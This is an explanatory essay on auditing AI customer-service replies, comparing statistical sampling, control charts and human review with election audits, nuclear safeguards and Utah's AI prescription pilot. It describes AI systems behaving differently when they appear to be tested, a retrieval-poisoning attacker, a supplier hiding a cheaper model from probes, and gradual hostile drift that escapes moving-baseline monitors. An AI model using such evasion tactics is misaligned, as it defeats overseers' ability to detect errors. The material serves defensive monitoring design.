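Nobody has found a setting on an AI model that lowers the rate of dangerous outputs by a known factor. Minimizing the model's randomness removes most of the variation in its answers to one request, but a slightly different wording can still produce a bad answer, and will then produce it nearly every time. Jones and colleagues' forecasting rule is the closest thing to a law, but it describes how risk grows with use and doesn't identify anything the company could adjust. They tested it over at most a thousandfold increase in requests, and its forecasts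 were often several times too high or too low.

Each extra minute of heat kills about the same fraction of the surviving microbes, so manufacturers can multiply the reductions together. Extra checks on AI output are less dependable, because the dangerous replies that pass the first check tend to be the hard ones. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only about 5% of the commands that the automated check had missed. If two checks each miss 11% of dangerous replies, only 1.2% get through both, provided the checks are independent. A company that multiplied its checkers' miss rates without that independence would overestimate its safety.

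Some drugs have no such law either. Heat would destroy many biological medicines, so manufacturers fill them under *aseptic* conditions, keeping microbes out at every step instead of killing them at the end. According to the US standards chapter, nobody can calculate the chance of contamination for these products from a killing rate. Manufacturers estimate it from practice runs, in which they fill containers with a liquid that microbes grow in and count how many become contaminated. PIC/S does not allow them to drop the sterility test for these products.

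An AI pipeline is more like aseptic filling. The company can keep bad documents out of the search index, test the instructions and run practice requests, but it can't calculate a one-in-a-million failure rate from its settings. It can get closer to that level where ordinary software does part of the work. For example, a program could block any reply that names a recalled product without the approved warning, and the company could test it on every product on the list. The program would still miss a reply that told a customer that "your heater" was safe without naming the model.

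## What changes when the errors are deliberate?

The wrong answer about the heater was an accident. Control charts are designed for accidental errors, which arise in the same way whether or not anyone is monitoring them. An old returns page in the search index causes wrong refunds in both audited and unaudited replies, so the company can learn something about the other 9,800 replies from the 200 it grades. Someone who wants errors to happen can take the monitoring into account when deciding how many to cause, which replies to put them in and how to make them look.

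The waiting times calculated earlier for the proportion chart assume a rise in the defect rate of a given size, but an adversary chooses the size. If someone causes 20 altered replies a day, the defect rate rises from 2% to 2.2%, and the chart takes 72 days on average to raise an alarm. By then, about 1,400 altered replies have gone out. The company may well dismiss the alarm, because the chart gives a false one every 134 days anyway.

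### Attackers, suppliers and the model itself

An outside attacker might plant misleading text in a document that the assistant retrieves, or word requests to get money they aren't owed. They can confine the errors to a few of their own accounts. Customer complaints exposed several of the accidental faults described earlier but won't help here, because nobody complains about a refund that is too generous.

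A dishonest supplier might charge for a good model and serve a cheaper one where it expects no test. The hourly one-letter request that Chauvin and colleagues used to detect changes works when the supplier isn't trying to hide anything, but a dishonest supplier could recognise such an odd request and answer it with the good model. The company would do better to test with copies of real customer requests, and it shouldn't rely on the supplier's own logs or model to grade the answers.

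The model itself might behave differently when it appears to be under test. This could happen even if nobody planned it, because training could produce good behaviour in situations that look like tests but not in others. The company's 3,000 test questions about recalled heaters would then show only how the assistant answers when it appears to be under test. Adding more questions would make that estimate more precise, but no better as a guide to how the assistant answers customers.

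Grading real replies, drawn at random only after the assistant has written them, helps against all three. The company should grade the saved reply rather than resend the request, because a second request could get different treatment.

### What a random sample still guarantees

Suppose someone has altered D of the day's 10,000 replies, and the company audits 200. Each altered reply has a 98% chance of staying out of the sample, so all of them stay out with a probability of about 0.98ᴰ. The chance of drawing at least one is therefore:

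1 − 0.98ᴰ

| Altered replies (D) | Chance that the audit draws at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 149 | 95% |

The formula holds regardless of who altered the replies or why, as long as they could not predict which replies would be drawn for the audit. If the company always audited the first 200 replies of the morning, an attacker who knew this could alter thousands of later ones without risk of the audit catching them.

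D also increases over time if the company audits every day. At 20 altered replies a day, the audits would have a 96% chance of sampling at least one within eight days, long before the chart's alarm, which comes on day 72 on average. But the chart only counts defects, so someone has to examine the altered reply and ask how the defect came about.

That is hard because eight days of samples also contain about 32 ordinary defects. An altered reply stands out only if it contains an error that the assistant almost never makes by accident, such as sending a refund to an account that doesn't belong to the customer. If the grader recognises half of the altered replies in the sample, there must be 69 altered replies in total for an even chance of catching one, and 299 for a 95% chance.

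Random sampling therefore protects the company against harm that needs many bad outputs. The audit will probably catch a fraud that depends on 300 small refunds. But if an attacker needs only one reply that reveals a customer's home address, that reply has a 98% chance of escaping the audit, just as the heater reply did. Accidental failures can be just as rare, but an attacker can aim for the most damaging reply.

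### Why 80 ballots can check a statewide election

This kind of protection suits elections, because changing the winner usually means changing many votes. Almost all American jurisdictions count votes by computer, and someone who replaced the counting software could shift votes without any visible sign. Appel and Stark (2020), in *Evidence-Based Elections*, recommend a *risk-limiting audit*, in which officials compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the reported result. They keep drawing ballots until the evidence for that result is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. With a risk limit of 5%, the audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting a wrong outcome.

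Such an audit can be very small. In California's 2018 primary for governor, the top two candidates advanced, and the second finished 618,215 votes ahead of the third, out of about 7.1 million ballots. Checking about 80 ballots would have been enough if officials could match each paper ballot to the computer's reading of it and found no errors. Moving one vote between the two candidates changes the gap by two, so a cheat would have had to alter at least 309,000 ballots, or 4.4% of the total. A random sample of 80 would miss all of them only about 3% of the time.

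The *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* explains that the calculation's guarantee holds even if the errors aren't random, because the calculation uses worst-case assumptions about them. But the guarantee depends on two conditions that factory control charts rarely need.

One safeguard against deliberate errors is an independent record, such as a paper ballot that the voter marked by hand, which stays the same whatever the software does later. Appel and Stark compare auditing the voting system's own electronic records to asking a defendant whether they are guilty. They also want officials to account for every ballot, check the seals on the boxes and review the custody logs, because an audit against a doctored paper trail could confirm the wrong winner or overturn the right one.

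The other condition is that nobody can predict the draw. Someone who compromises the random selection can make the audit approve the wrong winner, according to *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023). Officials therefore publish the tallies before throwing dice in public to start the random number generator. Texas did this with 20 ten-sided dice in November 2026, for its first statewide risk-limiting audit. Radcliffe (2026), in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, reports that 16 states already use the method. Georgia also rolled 20 dice that month, for an audit in 20 counties, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026).

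The sample a state needs to audit an election depends mainly on the margin and hardly at all on the number of voters, so the fact that the Texas audit looks at only a fraction of the votes is no reason for the full hand count some critics wanted. The reported margin in the Senate race was 12 percentage points, for which Appel and Stark's formula gives about 60 ballots if officials can match individual ballots to the computer's readings. A sample of ballots can't show who was entitled to vote, which one critic also wanted checked. Appel and Stark leave that to a separate review of the records.

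The company can copy both conditions at little expense. It can store each reply, with the order record it was based on, where neither the assistant nor the supplier can change it. After the day's last reply, it can draw the sample using a random number generated only then. But it has no equivalent of the margin, so it has to decide for itself how many altered replies would amount to a serious loss.

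### Nuclear inspectors and the missing fuel

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The plant operator who shows them the material may be the one who has taken it, so they plan their sampling from the start on the assumption that the operator may have replaced real items with dummies.

The agency starts from a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of material from which someone could make one nuclear explosive. For low-enriched uranium, the kind in most power reactors, this is 75 kg of the isotope uranium-235. Krieger and Burr write in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the agency judges a plan by its chance of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to yield that amount.

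A training text from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Geist (2017), in *IAEA Sampling Plan*, works through a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235:

1. Dividing 75 by 5.2 gives 14.4, so an operator would have to replace at least 15 assemblies.
2. The agency wants a 50% chance of detection for this type of material.
3. If inspectors measure four random assemblies, they have a 48% chance of picking at least one dummy. With five, the chance is 56%, so they measure five.

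For plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which are easier to turn into a weapon, the agency aims for 90%. In this example, that would mean checking 14 assemblies instead of five. Inspectors also count all the assemblies, because a random sample of those present can't reveal that one is missing.

A 50% chance of detection is a serious risk for an operator who replaced 15 assemblies. The plan offers almost no protection against the loss of a single assembly, because inspectors would pick it only 5% of the time. The agency accepts this because one assembly holds far too little uranium for a bomb. The company could reason the same way about refunds. If a typical false refund costs £50 and the company wants to catch a fraud before it loses £7,500, it needs to detect a fraud of 150 refunds. Auditing 200 replies a day gives a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them.

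The inspectors' job is easier in one respect. A dummy fuel assembly has no innocent explanation, so finding one is enough to show deception, whereas the company finds about four ordinary defects in every sample.

### Charts that follow a slow change

So far the company has compared each day with a fixed baseline. That works badly if the system is supposed to change, as AI agents do when they keep memories and learn from one another. The company could recalculate the baseline from recent data, but then someone who introduces a harmful change slowly enough can shift the baseline too, so the comparison may miss it.

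In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tested this in a simulation with five AI agents and 50 questions. The answers to 40 of the questions never changed, while each of the other ten had a 4% chance of changing at every step. Each agent started with some of the answers and had to learn the rest by asking the other agents. To monitor the group, the researchers put the questions to every agent, converted the replies into numbers and reduced these to one figure per step for the whole group, which they charted.

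The chart soon raised repeated alarms when its baseline was fixed on steps 100 to 300, although the agents were only keeping up with new answers. When the baseline moved to cover the previous 200 steps, the charted figure stayed mostly within its limits.

The researchers then programmed one agent to give the others a planted phrase instead of real answers, eventually 75% of the time. When the agent made this change within ten steps, the moving chart raised several alarms in a row. When the change took 800 steps, the chart's limits moved with the figure, which stayed mostly inside them, and the other agents' accuracy settled at a lower level. The researchers also did 100 repeat runs, using a simple program in place of the language model to save money. In these runs, the slow change set off fewer alarms than a faster one, and with the widest limits its alarm rate was almost the same as when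 no agent misbehaved.

Larger simulations gave mixed results. In one network of 100,000 agents, 100 bad agents spread the planted phrase to the memories of 57% of the others, and the chart raised no more alarms than in matching runs without bad agents. With only ten bad agents and few connections between agents, the phrase reached about 1%. With the original 50 questions, a single bad agent reached all the other agents, but the alarm rate rose by 40% to 80% in networks of 1,000 or more.

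Helm and colleagues prove part of the trade-off between moving and fixed baselines. After a sudden, lasting change, a chart with a moving baseline is more likely than usual to raise an alarm, but only until its window fills with post-change readings. They also prove that a gradual change can move the system a given distance, up to some ceiling, while the alarm rate stays as close as you like to the normal false alarm rate. A fixed baseline detects such a change but also raises alarms over legitimate ones.

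These proofs assume that normal readings are independent and follow the same distribution throughout, which Helm and colleagues concede is true neither in practice nor in their own simulation. The proofs also assume that the effect of the bad answers grows in proportion to their number and that there are enough bad agents. The broader claim that no monitoring method can both tolerate honest learning and catch every hostile drift is a conjecture. So is the more hopeful claim that, for any particular slow change, someone could design a chart to catch it.

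The bad agents followed a script, so the study is no evidence that real models would behave like this. The agents were also very simple. The researchers calculated the charted figure after each run, using data from later steps that a live monitor would not have.

The same effect occurs with customer replies. Suppose the true defect rate rises gradually from 2% to 4% over 100 days, and the company recalculates its baseline each day from the previous 20 days. When the rate reaches 4%, the baseline is already about 3.8%, and an alarm takes 16 defects instead of ten. The daily chance of an alarm is then about 0.7%, no higher than at the start, whereas it would be 28% with the original baseline.

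The trade-off is easier for the company than it was for Helm's monitor, because the company charts errors rather than changes in behaviour. An assistant that learns the new returns policy gives different answers, but a grader with the current policy won't mark them as defective. In the simulation, too, someone who knew the right answers could have seen the other agents' accuracy fall. A fixed baseline for the defect rate should therefore cause fewer false alarms than a fixed baseline for behaviour, as long as graders can still recognise the errors. When an alarm has an innocent cause, such as harder questions, a person can reset the baseline. That person may be wrong about the cause, so the trade-off remains, but they can look at evidence that isn't on the chart.

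### Harold Shipman's patients

Harold Shipman, an English general practitioner, murdered patients for more than two decades, mostly older women and usually by injecting them with diamorphine. By 2004, the public inquiry had identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes how statisticians tried to work out when a chart could have exposed him.

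A cumulative sum chart, which compares each doctor's patient deaths with the expected number, could in theory have detected Shipman at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. That would have saved many lives, but it would have been too late for dozens of people, since the woman he killed in January 1986 was his 65th victim.

Nobody had the data to draw that chart at the time. Even with the data, someone would have had to monitor more than 27,000 general practitioners in England and Wales. The usual alarm limits balance false and true alarms for only one doctor at a time. A feasibility study for the inquiry charted 1,009 doctors from 1993 to 1999, and twelve crossed the alarm limit, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. At the same rate, charts for all 27,000 doctors would have put about 300 others under suspicion.

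Better adjustment for the patients' health would reduce that number, but the records contained little about it. Death rates varied more than thirtyfold between doctors even after the researchers allowed for age. Such differences can easily mislead. In some settings, for example, most deaths occur in the morning, so a nurse who usually works mornings will have more deaths on their shifts without having done anything wrong (Royal Statistical Society, *Dealing with uncertainty in medical murder cases*, 2022). Spiegelhalter and Best conclude that monitoring would be feasible with good data, but only as a screening tool that leads to a cautious investigation in stages.

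An organisation that charts each of its thousands of AI agents will have the same problem. Charting 1,000 agents with the proportion chart from the customer example would produce seven or eight false alarms a day.

The case also shows what a chart can add to checking individual items. Shipman often falsified death certificates and medical notes, according to *Canada's Medical Assistance in Dying System can Enable Healthcare Serial Killing*, so each death could look natural on paper. But he couldn't hide the number of deaths, which is all a chart needs. He was caught without a chart, after a clinician and a taxi driver reported how many of his patients were dying.

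### Many shallow checks or a few deep ones

Having a person approve every output, instead of checking a sample, offers limited protection against deliberate errors. Even one harmful reply would have to get past a reader, but deliberate errors are usually made to look sound, and reviewers are bad at catching even undisguised errors. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of commands that were plainly dangerous.

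Voting machines provide a closer parallel. Some print a paper ballot from the voter's touchscreen choices for the voter to check, which is a form of item-by-item approval. Appel and Stark cite an experiment in which the machine was programmed to change one vote on every ballot, and only 7% of voters noticed. In a real election in Tennessee, 47% of voters didn't look at the printed ballot, and the rest looked at it for an average of 3.9 seconds, though it listed 18 contests.

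If a hacked voting machine changes 5% of the votes in a contest, and 7% of the affected voters notice and correct theirs, the machine still steals 4.65% of the votes. About one voter in 285 complains, but officials can do little because none of these voters can prove what they chose on the screen. An audit won't help, since the paper ballots it relies on already contain the changed votes. This is why Appel and Stark prefer ballots that voters mark by hand.

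With its 17 staff hours a day, the company can read 1,000 replies quickly or check 200 properly. The careful check takes five times as long, so it is worth doing only if its detection rate is more than five times as high. The detection rates in this table are invented, because none of the experiments described so far measured them for disguised errors in text.

| | 1,000 one-minute checks | 200 five-minute checks |
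|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors: share caught when checked | 80% | 95% |
| Obvious errors needed for an even chance of catching one | 9 | 37 |
| Disguised errors: share caught when checked | 5% | 80% |
| Disguised errors needed for an even chance of catching one | 139 | 43 |

Quick checks are much better for catching obvious errors because they cover more replies, but careful checks are better for disguised errors, as long as they use evidence that the deceiver could not alter. Without such evidence, rereading a fluent letter for five minutes may catch no more than rereading it for one.

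Approving every draft is still more likely than the audit to catch a single disguised reply. At the same invented rates, approval would stop the reply 5% of the time, while the audit would find it 1.6% of the time, and only after it was sent. But if the company carefully checked 2,000 random drafts a day before sending them, which would take the same 167 hours as approval, it would stop the reply 16% of the time. None of these methods is reliable enough where one reply could do serious harm.

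An adversary who knows how the company checks will adapt, disguising errors if the checks are shallow and making fewer of them if the checks are rare. Nuclear inspectors therefore mix their methods. An operator who steals material by emptying whole containers has to empty only a few, but a rough measurement of an emptied container will reveal the theft. One who takes a little from each container can get past a rough measurement, but has to take from many. In Geist's example of a plant with 200 items averaging 5 kg each, an operator stealing 75 kg evenly would take 7.5% from every item, so a precise measurement of any one would show a loss. The inspection agency's software therefore assigns six rough measurements, three finer ones and one laboratory analysis.

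## Which outputs should still be checked before release?

A company that can't check every draft carefully has to choose which ones a person reads before release. Deming had a rule for the same choice in factories, based on the costs of a check and of a missed error. The rule needs some changes to fit AI output, mainly because reviewers miss so many errors.

### Deming's cost rule

Deming, in *Fuera de crisis*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, compares two costs. Testing one part costs k₁, whether or not the part is bad. A bad part that gets through costs k₂, because someone has to take the finished product apart, repair it and test it again. If a share p of the parts are bad, skipping the test costs p × k₂ per part on average. Testing is therefore cheaper when

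p > k₁ ÷ k₂

and otherwise the factory should test nothing. Testing half the parts is never the cheapest plan, because every part has the same chance of being bad. If a test is worth its price for one part, it is worth it for all of them.

Deming's example is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost 30 cents and a repair $30, so testing made sense only if more than 1% of the circuits were bad, and about 0.015% were. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) calculates that testing added $17.76 to the cost of a television with 60 circuits.

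Suppose that checking a customer reply costs $2 and an escaped error costs $500 on average. The threshold is 0.4%, and 2% of the drafts are defective, so the company should check them all. But that assumes a check that catches every defect. With a real reviewer, the company saves $500 only on the defects the reviewer catches, so the test becomes

p × detection rate > k₁ ÷ k₂

A reviewer who catches 85% of errors, as See's factory inspectors did, passes easily at 1.7%. One who catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, fails at 0.27%. The company's 10,000 daily checks cost $20,000. Good reviewers prevent $85,000 of losses a day, but poor ones prevent only $13,600, so the company would save $6,400 a day by not employing them. Reviewers break even when they catch 20% of errors.

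Allowing for missed errors also weakens one of Deming's own examples. At a New York bank, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost $500, so checking that caught every error would save money if more than one transaction in 2,000 was wrong. The bank made at least one error in 1,000, so Deming recommended checking everything. But Deming also writes that a checker in this kind of work may find only half the errors, or two thirds at best. If the checker finds half, checking only breaks even at one error in 1,000. For critical work, Deming preferred to have two people do the calculation separately and a machine compare the results. Software that recalculates each refund gives much the same protection.

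The rule is more useful when the company applies it to each type of reply separately. Refund replies are defective 6% of the time, so a reviewer needs to catch only 6.7% of the errors to be worth the money, which even the poor reviewers do. Delivery replies are defective 1% of the time, so a reviewer needs to catch 40% of the errors.

### What the sum leaves out

The most obvious omission is the cost of false rejections. If reviewers made them at the same rate as See's inspectors, they would wrongly reject 3,430 drafts a day. The good reviewers save the company $6.50 per draft after the cost of the checks, but that saving disappears if each false rejection costs more than about $19 in staff time and delay.

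The cost of an escape is also hard to estimate. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts the logic of Deming's formula but points out that most of this cost is usually damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. One alternative is to use the formula to calculate how much an escape would have to cost to justify checking.

The heater reply was the one dangerous answer among 10,000. If nine in ten such replies are among the 500 about product safety, paying reviewers to read those 500 is worthwhile when a dangerous reply costs more than about $1,300 with good reviewers, or about $8,200 with poor ones. A house fire costs far more than either figure, so the company can decide without a precise estimate. Having good reviewers read the other 9,500 replies just to catch the remaining dangerous ones would be worthwhile only if each dangerous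 reply cost more than about $220,000.

The k₂ in the formula should include the customer's loss as well as the company's. If a reply wrongly refuses a customer a $60 refund and the customer never complains, the company keeps the $60. A company that counts only its own losses will conclude that such replies don't need checking.

Finally, a check is worth less when another check has already run. If an automated check catches 89% of the defects, as Anthropic's did with planted commands, only 0.22% of the drafts that pass it are defective. Paying $2 a draft for a person who catches 85% of those is worthwhile only if a released defect costs more than about $1,070. If the person catches 5% of what the software missed, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold is about $18,000. I think this is the strongest argument against routine human approval after a good automated check, but approval should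 stay wherever a released defect costs more than the threshold.

### What today's sample can't decide

When a process is stable, the result of a daily audit of 200 replies doesn't help the company decide whether to check the rest of that day's replies. The statistician Alexander Mood proved in 1943 that when each item fails independently with the same known probability, the number of defects in a sample has no correlation with the number in the remainder. Deming concedes that this is hard to believe, but with a steady defect rate of 2%, the company should expect 196 defects in the other 9,800 replies whether the sample contains none or nine.

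The company can still combine the daily samples to get the estimate of p that it needs for the cost rule. But when all the days are alike, it can't use one day's sample to pick out a bad day.

If the defect rate varies from day to day, though, a sample does help predict how many defects remain. Suppose the rate is 1% on half of all days and 3% on the other half. A sample with eight defects almost certainly comes from a 3% day, and the company should expect about 290 more among the remaining replies. After a sample with none, it should expect about 100. So it makes sense to hold back the rest of a batch because of its sample only if there is some reason to think the process is unstable.

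Deming called the worst case of this "chaos" and recommended rules for it by Joyce Orsini. Under these rules, an inspector checks everything if a missed defect costs at least 1,000 times as much as a check, and nothing if it costs less than ten times as much. In between, the inspector checks 200 items, accepts the rest if all 200 are good, and checks the rest if even one is bad. The company's ratio is 250, so the rule for the middle range would apply to, say, 5,000 letters drafted overnight just after the supplier had changed the model. At the usual 2% defect rate, though, a sample of 200 contains at least one defect 98% of the time, so the company would read nearly every batch in full.

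When a process is very good, checking only part of its output adds little assurance. Baudin considers a supplier that has delivered three bad parts in a million. A new batch of 1,000 parts has a 99.6% chance of being defect-free. Inspecting 260 of the parts and finding nothing wrong raises that chance to 99.7%.

The all-or-nothing result holds even if reviewers make mistakes, provided the mistakes are independent. It fails when the cost of the checks doesn't add up item by item, or when one check gives information about other items. Both happen with AI output. A reviewer's thousandth check of the day is worse than the tenth, so doubling the number of checks doesn't double the benefit. After a model update, the first few hundred checks are worth more than $2 each because they show whether the remaining thousands of items need checking at all.

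Papadakis, who supervised quality systems and inspection technology in a manufacturing department, notes that Deming's rule assumes someone watches the process continuously with control charts and that nothing made while it was out of control reaches the inspector. He also describes factories that inspected everything, as the rule required, and hoped to stop once the process improved. In several of them the process never improved, and they had to keep inspecting everything indefinitely.

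### How much effort to put into a check

So far a check has been something a reviewer either does or doesn't do. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats it as a search that can be long or short. If a defect is present and takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

Each extra minute therefore finds less than the one before. If an escape costs c minutes of someone's time later on, and fixing a defect that the reviewer finds costs R minutes, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate q is above

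q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

and the best time to spend is κ × ln(q ÷ q†).

In Lijo's example, a defect takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix, and ten hours to deal with if it escapes. The threshold is therefore about 0.85%. The reviewer should spend 4.3 minutes on each draft if 2% of drafts are wrong, and 12.3 minutes if 10% are. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. According to this model, a better AI system saves a sensible reviewer time but doesn't reduce escapes until it is good enough to need no checking. Making errors easier to find, for instance by showing the order record beside the draft, does reduce escapes.

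The model also estimates the loss from misplaced trust. At high enough error rates, a reviewer who believes the system errs a tenth as often as it does will finish each draft about 12 minutes sooner, but counting the extra errors that escape review, the net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft. Distrusting the system by the same factor wastes only about seven minutes.

Lijo tested some of this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked one-page briefs containing nine figures from companies' financial filings, some with one planted error, and it could look up lines of the original statements. The experiment fixed the number of lookups and used 25 defective briefs for each setting:

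| Lookups allowed | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 (every line) | 100% |

The first lookup was the most productive, as the model predicts. But when the reviewer could choose how much to check, it nearly always did either all nine lookups or none. It switched between the two at roughly the error rate where the costs in its instructions made checking and not checking equally costly.

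The reviewer's performance depended heavily on how error-prone it believed the drafts were. In 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30%, a reviewer given the correct rate let no wrong figures through. When told that the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. It fixed the error every time it looked at a line that exposed it. A warning to treat the 3% rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

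The study tested one AI model whose instructions stated its costs, so the results aren't direct evidence about people. Nine lookups were also enough to check the whole brief, while real work can rarely be checked in full. Still, the results suggest that a company using an AI reviewer should not let the reviewer's opinion of the assistant determine how much gets checked. For example, the company can have software refuse a verdict on a refund reply until the reviewer has opened the order and the current policy.

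Lijo also calculates how many clean audits would justify ending the checks. By the rule of three, it takes about 3 ÷ q† in a row to show that the error rate is below q†. For the company's threshold of 0.4%, that is 750 audits, which at $2 each cost $1,500, the same as three escapes. The total always equals the cost of about three escapes, because the number of audits is 3 × k₂ ÷ k₁ and each costs k₁. That is cheap for ordinary errors, but an error that costs $1 million would require 1.5 million clean audits with no change to the pipeline, so in practice the checks for it would never end.

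### A combined scheme

The company can now divide its replies by what an error would cost and how well software can catch it.

| Type of reply | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Product safety, closing an account, unusually large refunds | Software rules, then a person's approval | Careful audit of a sample of approved replies |
| Other refunds and complaints | Software recalculates the amounts and an AI model checks the promises; a person reads whatever either one flags | Random audit, with extra replies of this type |
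| Deliveries and other routine questions | An AI model checks the draft | Random audit |

Automated inspection covers every output because it is cheap. A five-cent check pays for itself if it catches one $500 error in 10,000 drafts, as long as it doesn't hold up too many good ones. It is good enough to replace a person when the defects it misses cost less than a person's check would. Those defects can be estimated by auditing the replies it passes.

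Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends something similar for programming agents. An agent should gain authority step by step within one type of action, and a good record with one type shouldn't count towards another. Some actions should always need approval, however good the agent's record. Jarmak also distinguishes an effective gate, which blocks a rejected action, from an advisory review, where the rejection is recorded but the action can still run. In the customer example, the software that sends replies should block any product-safety reply without an approval attached.

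#### Limits on reviewers' workload

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines failures that include human oversight becoming overloaded before people can intervene. A company can prevent this only by deciding in advance how much each reviewer may handle.

Reading 500 product-safety replies at five minutes each takes 42 hours a day. If each person reads at most 40 replies, in two 100-minute sessions, the company needs 13 people for less than half a day each. Every session is then under See and Drury's two-hour limit and well under 50 decisions. This reading and the daily audit together take 59 hours a day, compared with 167 hours for skimming all replies at one minute each.

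If the queue grows, for instance during a recall, either the replies have to wait or more people have to help. If the same 13 people were asked to read faster, they would end up approving replies without checking them properly, at a time when review matters most.

#### Planted errors

The company can know how well its reviewers catch errors only if it tests them, which it can do by planting known errors in their work. With 13 reviewers, one planted error each per day gives about 50 in four days. If the team catches 85% of them, its true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably within ten percentage points of 85%. This is precise enough to distinguish a good team from one that catches 13.6%, but not to rank individual reviewers after a week. The sending software has to block each planted draft in case the reviewer approves it.

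Planted errors can make the detection rate look too high, because they make errors more common and may be easier to spot than real ones. In Lijo's experiment, pooling all settings with at least one lookup, the AI reviewer caught 89% of errors in which a figure came from the wrong company, but only 44% to 67% of other errors, depending on the kind. The company should therefore copy its planted errors from real ones that earlier reviewers missed, and report the detection rate for each kind.

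#### Rules for tightening and relaxing review

Managers are tempted to relax checks after a quiet month and to restore them only after a scandal. Written rules help, and the American military had good ones for buying supplies. Brown and Rutemiller (1974), in *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes*, set them out:

- Relax inspection only after ten batches in a row have passed with few defects in total, production is steady and the person responsible agrees.
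- Return to normal inspection if a relaxed batch has too many defects.
- Tighten inspection when two of the last five batches have failed, and return to normal after five in a row have passed.
- Stop sampling altogether if inspection is still tightened after ten batches. The supplier then has to fix the process.

The rules deliberately make it harder to relax inspection than to tighten it. They also respond strongly to a change in quality. In one plan that Brown and Rutemiller analyse, designed for a defect rate of 1%, a supplier that keeps to that rate can expect to submit about 1,300 batches before the stopping rule applies, compared with 23 for a supplier whose rate is 2%.

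Their worked example also supports Deming's rule. With 4% of items defective, sampling costs $1.36 per item, inspecting everything costs $1.60, and inspecting nothing but replacing each defective item later costs $1.20. The extra 16 cents for sampling is in effect the price of insurance against the supplier getting worse.

The company could treat each week's audit of one type of reply as a batch. It would need some extra rules, because an AI system can change overnight in a way that a factory supplier's production line rarely does. A new model, or a large change to the instructions, should send every affected type back to normal or tightened review, whatever its record. One dangerous reply should do the same for its type.

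These rules shouldn't apply to the top row of the table. If the company audits 200 replies every day for ten weeks and finds nothing wrong, those 14,000 replies show only that fewer than about 1 in 4,700 are dangerous.

### Utah's prescription pilot

A program that began in Utah in January 2026 is due to move from full review to sampling. An AI system made by the company Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. It can't issue new prescriptions or renew controlled substances. Physicians review the system's output for the first 250 patients, according to the medical journal article *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

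Accounts of the next phase differ. Healthesystems describes a retrospective review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases. In the last phase, it will check cases at random. Neither phase had begun seven months into the pilot, when doctors were still reviewing the requests.

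In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because renewals the first physician had approved were not reviewed again. The physicians work with Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

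The physicians thought 31% of the system's refusals to renew were too cautious, and Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. That would change the process, so a careful scheme would restart the count.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but mentioned that an outside test had found possible weaknesses when someone deliberately tries to mislead the system. By the rule of three, if 250 patients had no serious errors, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Another 1,000 patients without one would lower that limit to 0.24%. If wrongly renewing a drug could seriously harm one patient in 1,000, neither phase would include enough patients to rule out harm at that rate.

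If a physician reviews a renewal only after it is issued, the patient may already be taking the drug. The phases would be safer if they depended on the drug as well as the number of patients, so that a low-risk cream could move to sampling while a drug with dangerous interactions still required a physician's approval.

Utah has nevertheless widened the experiment, with pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

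### Approval as accountability

Many people want a human to approve decisions for reasons other than catching errors. A named person who approved a decision can answer for it. Someone whose benefits are stopped or whose medicine is refused may feel entitled to have a person consider their case, even if software would have made fewer mistakes. A person can also make an exception that nobody wrote into the rules. If human review serves these purposes, a low detection rate is not enough reason to drop it.

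The dispute in Utah was partly about this question. In April the state's medical licensing board, which had learned of the pilot only after it went live, called for its immediate suspension. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a renewal meets the standard of care. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. That answer holds only while physicians review every refill, and the pilot is meant to end that practice.

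Utah's agreement with the company does provide other forms of accountability. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic is fully responsible for monitoring the system, and anyone harmed keeps every legal remedy against the company. Before handling a renewal, Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state. It reports monthly on approvals, refusals, complaints and how often physicians agreed, with excerpts from a random sample of cases. The state can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

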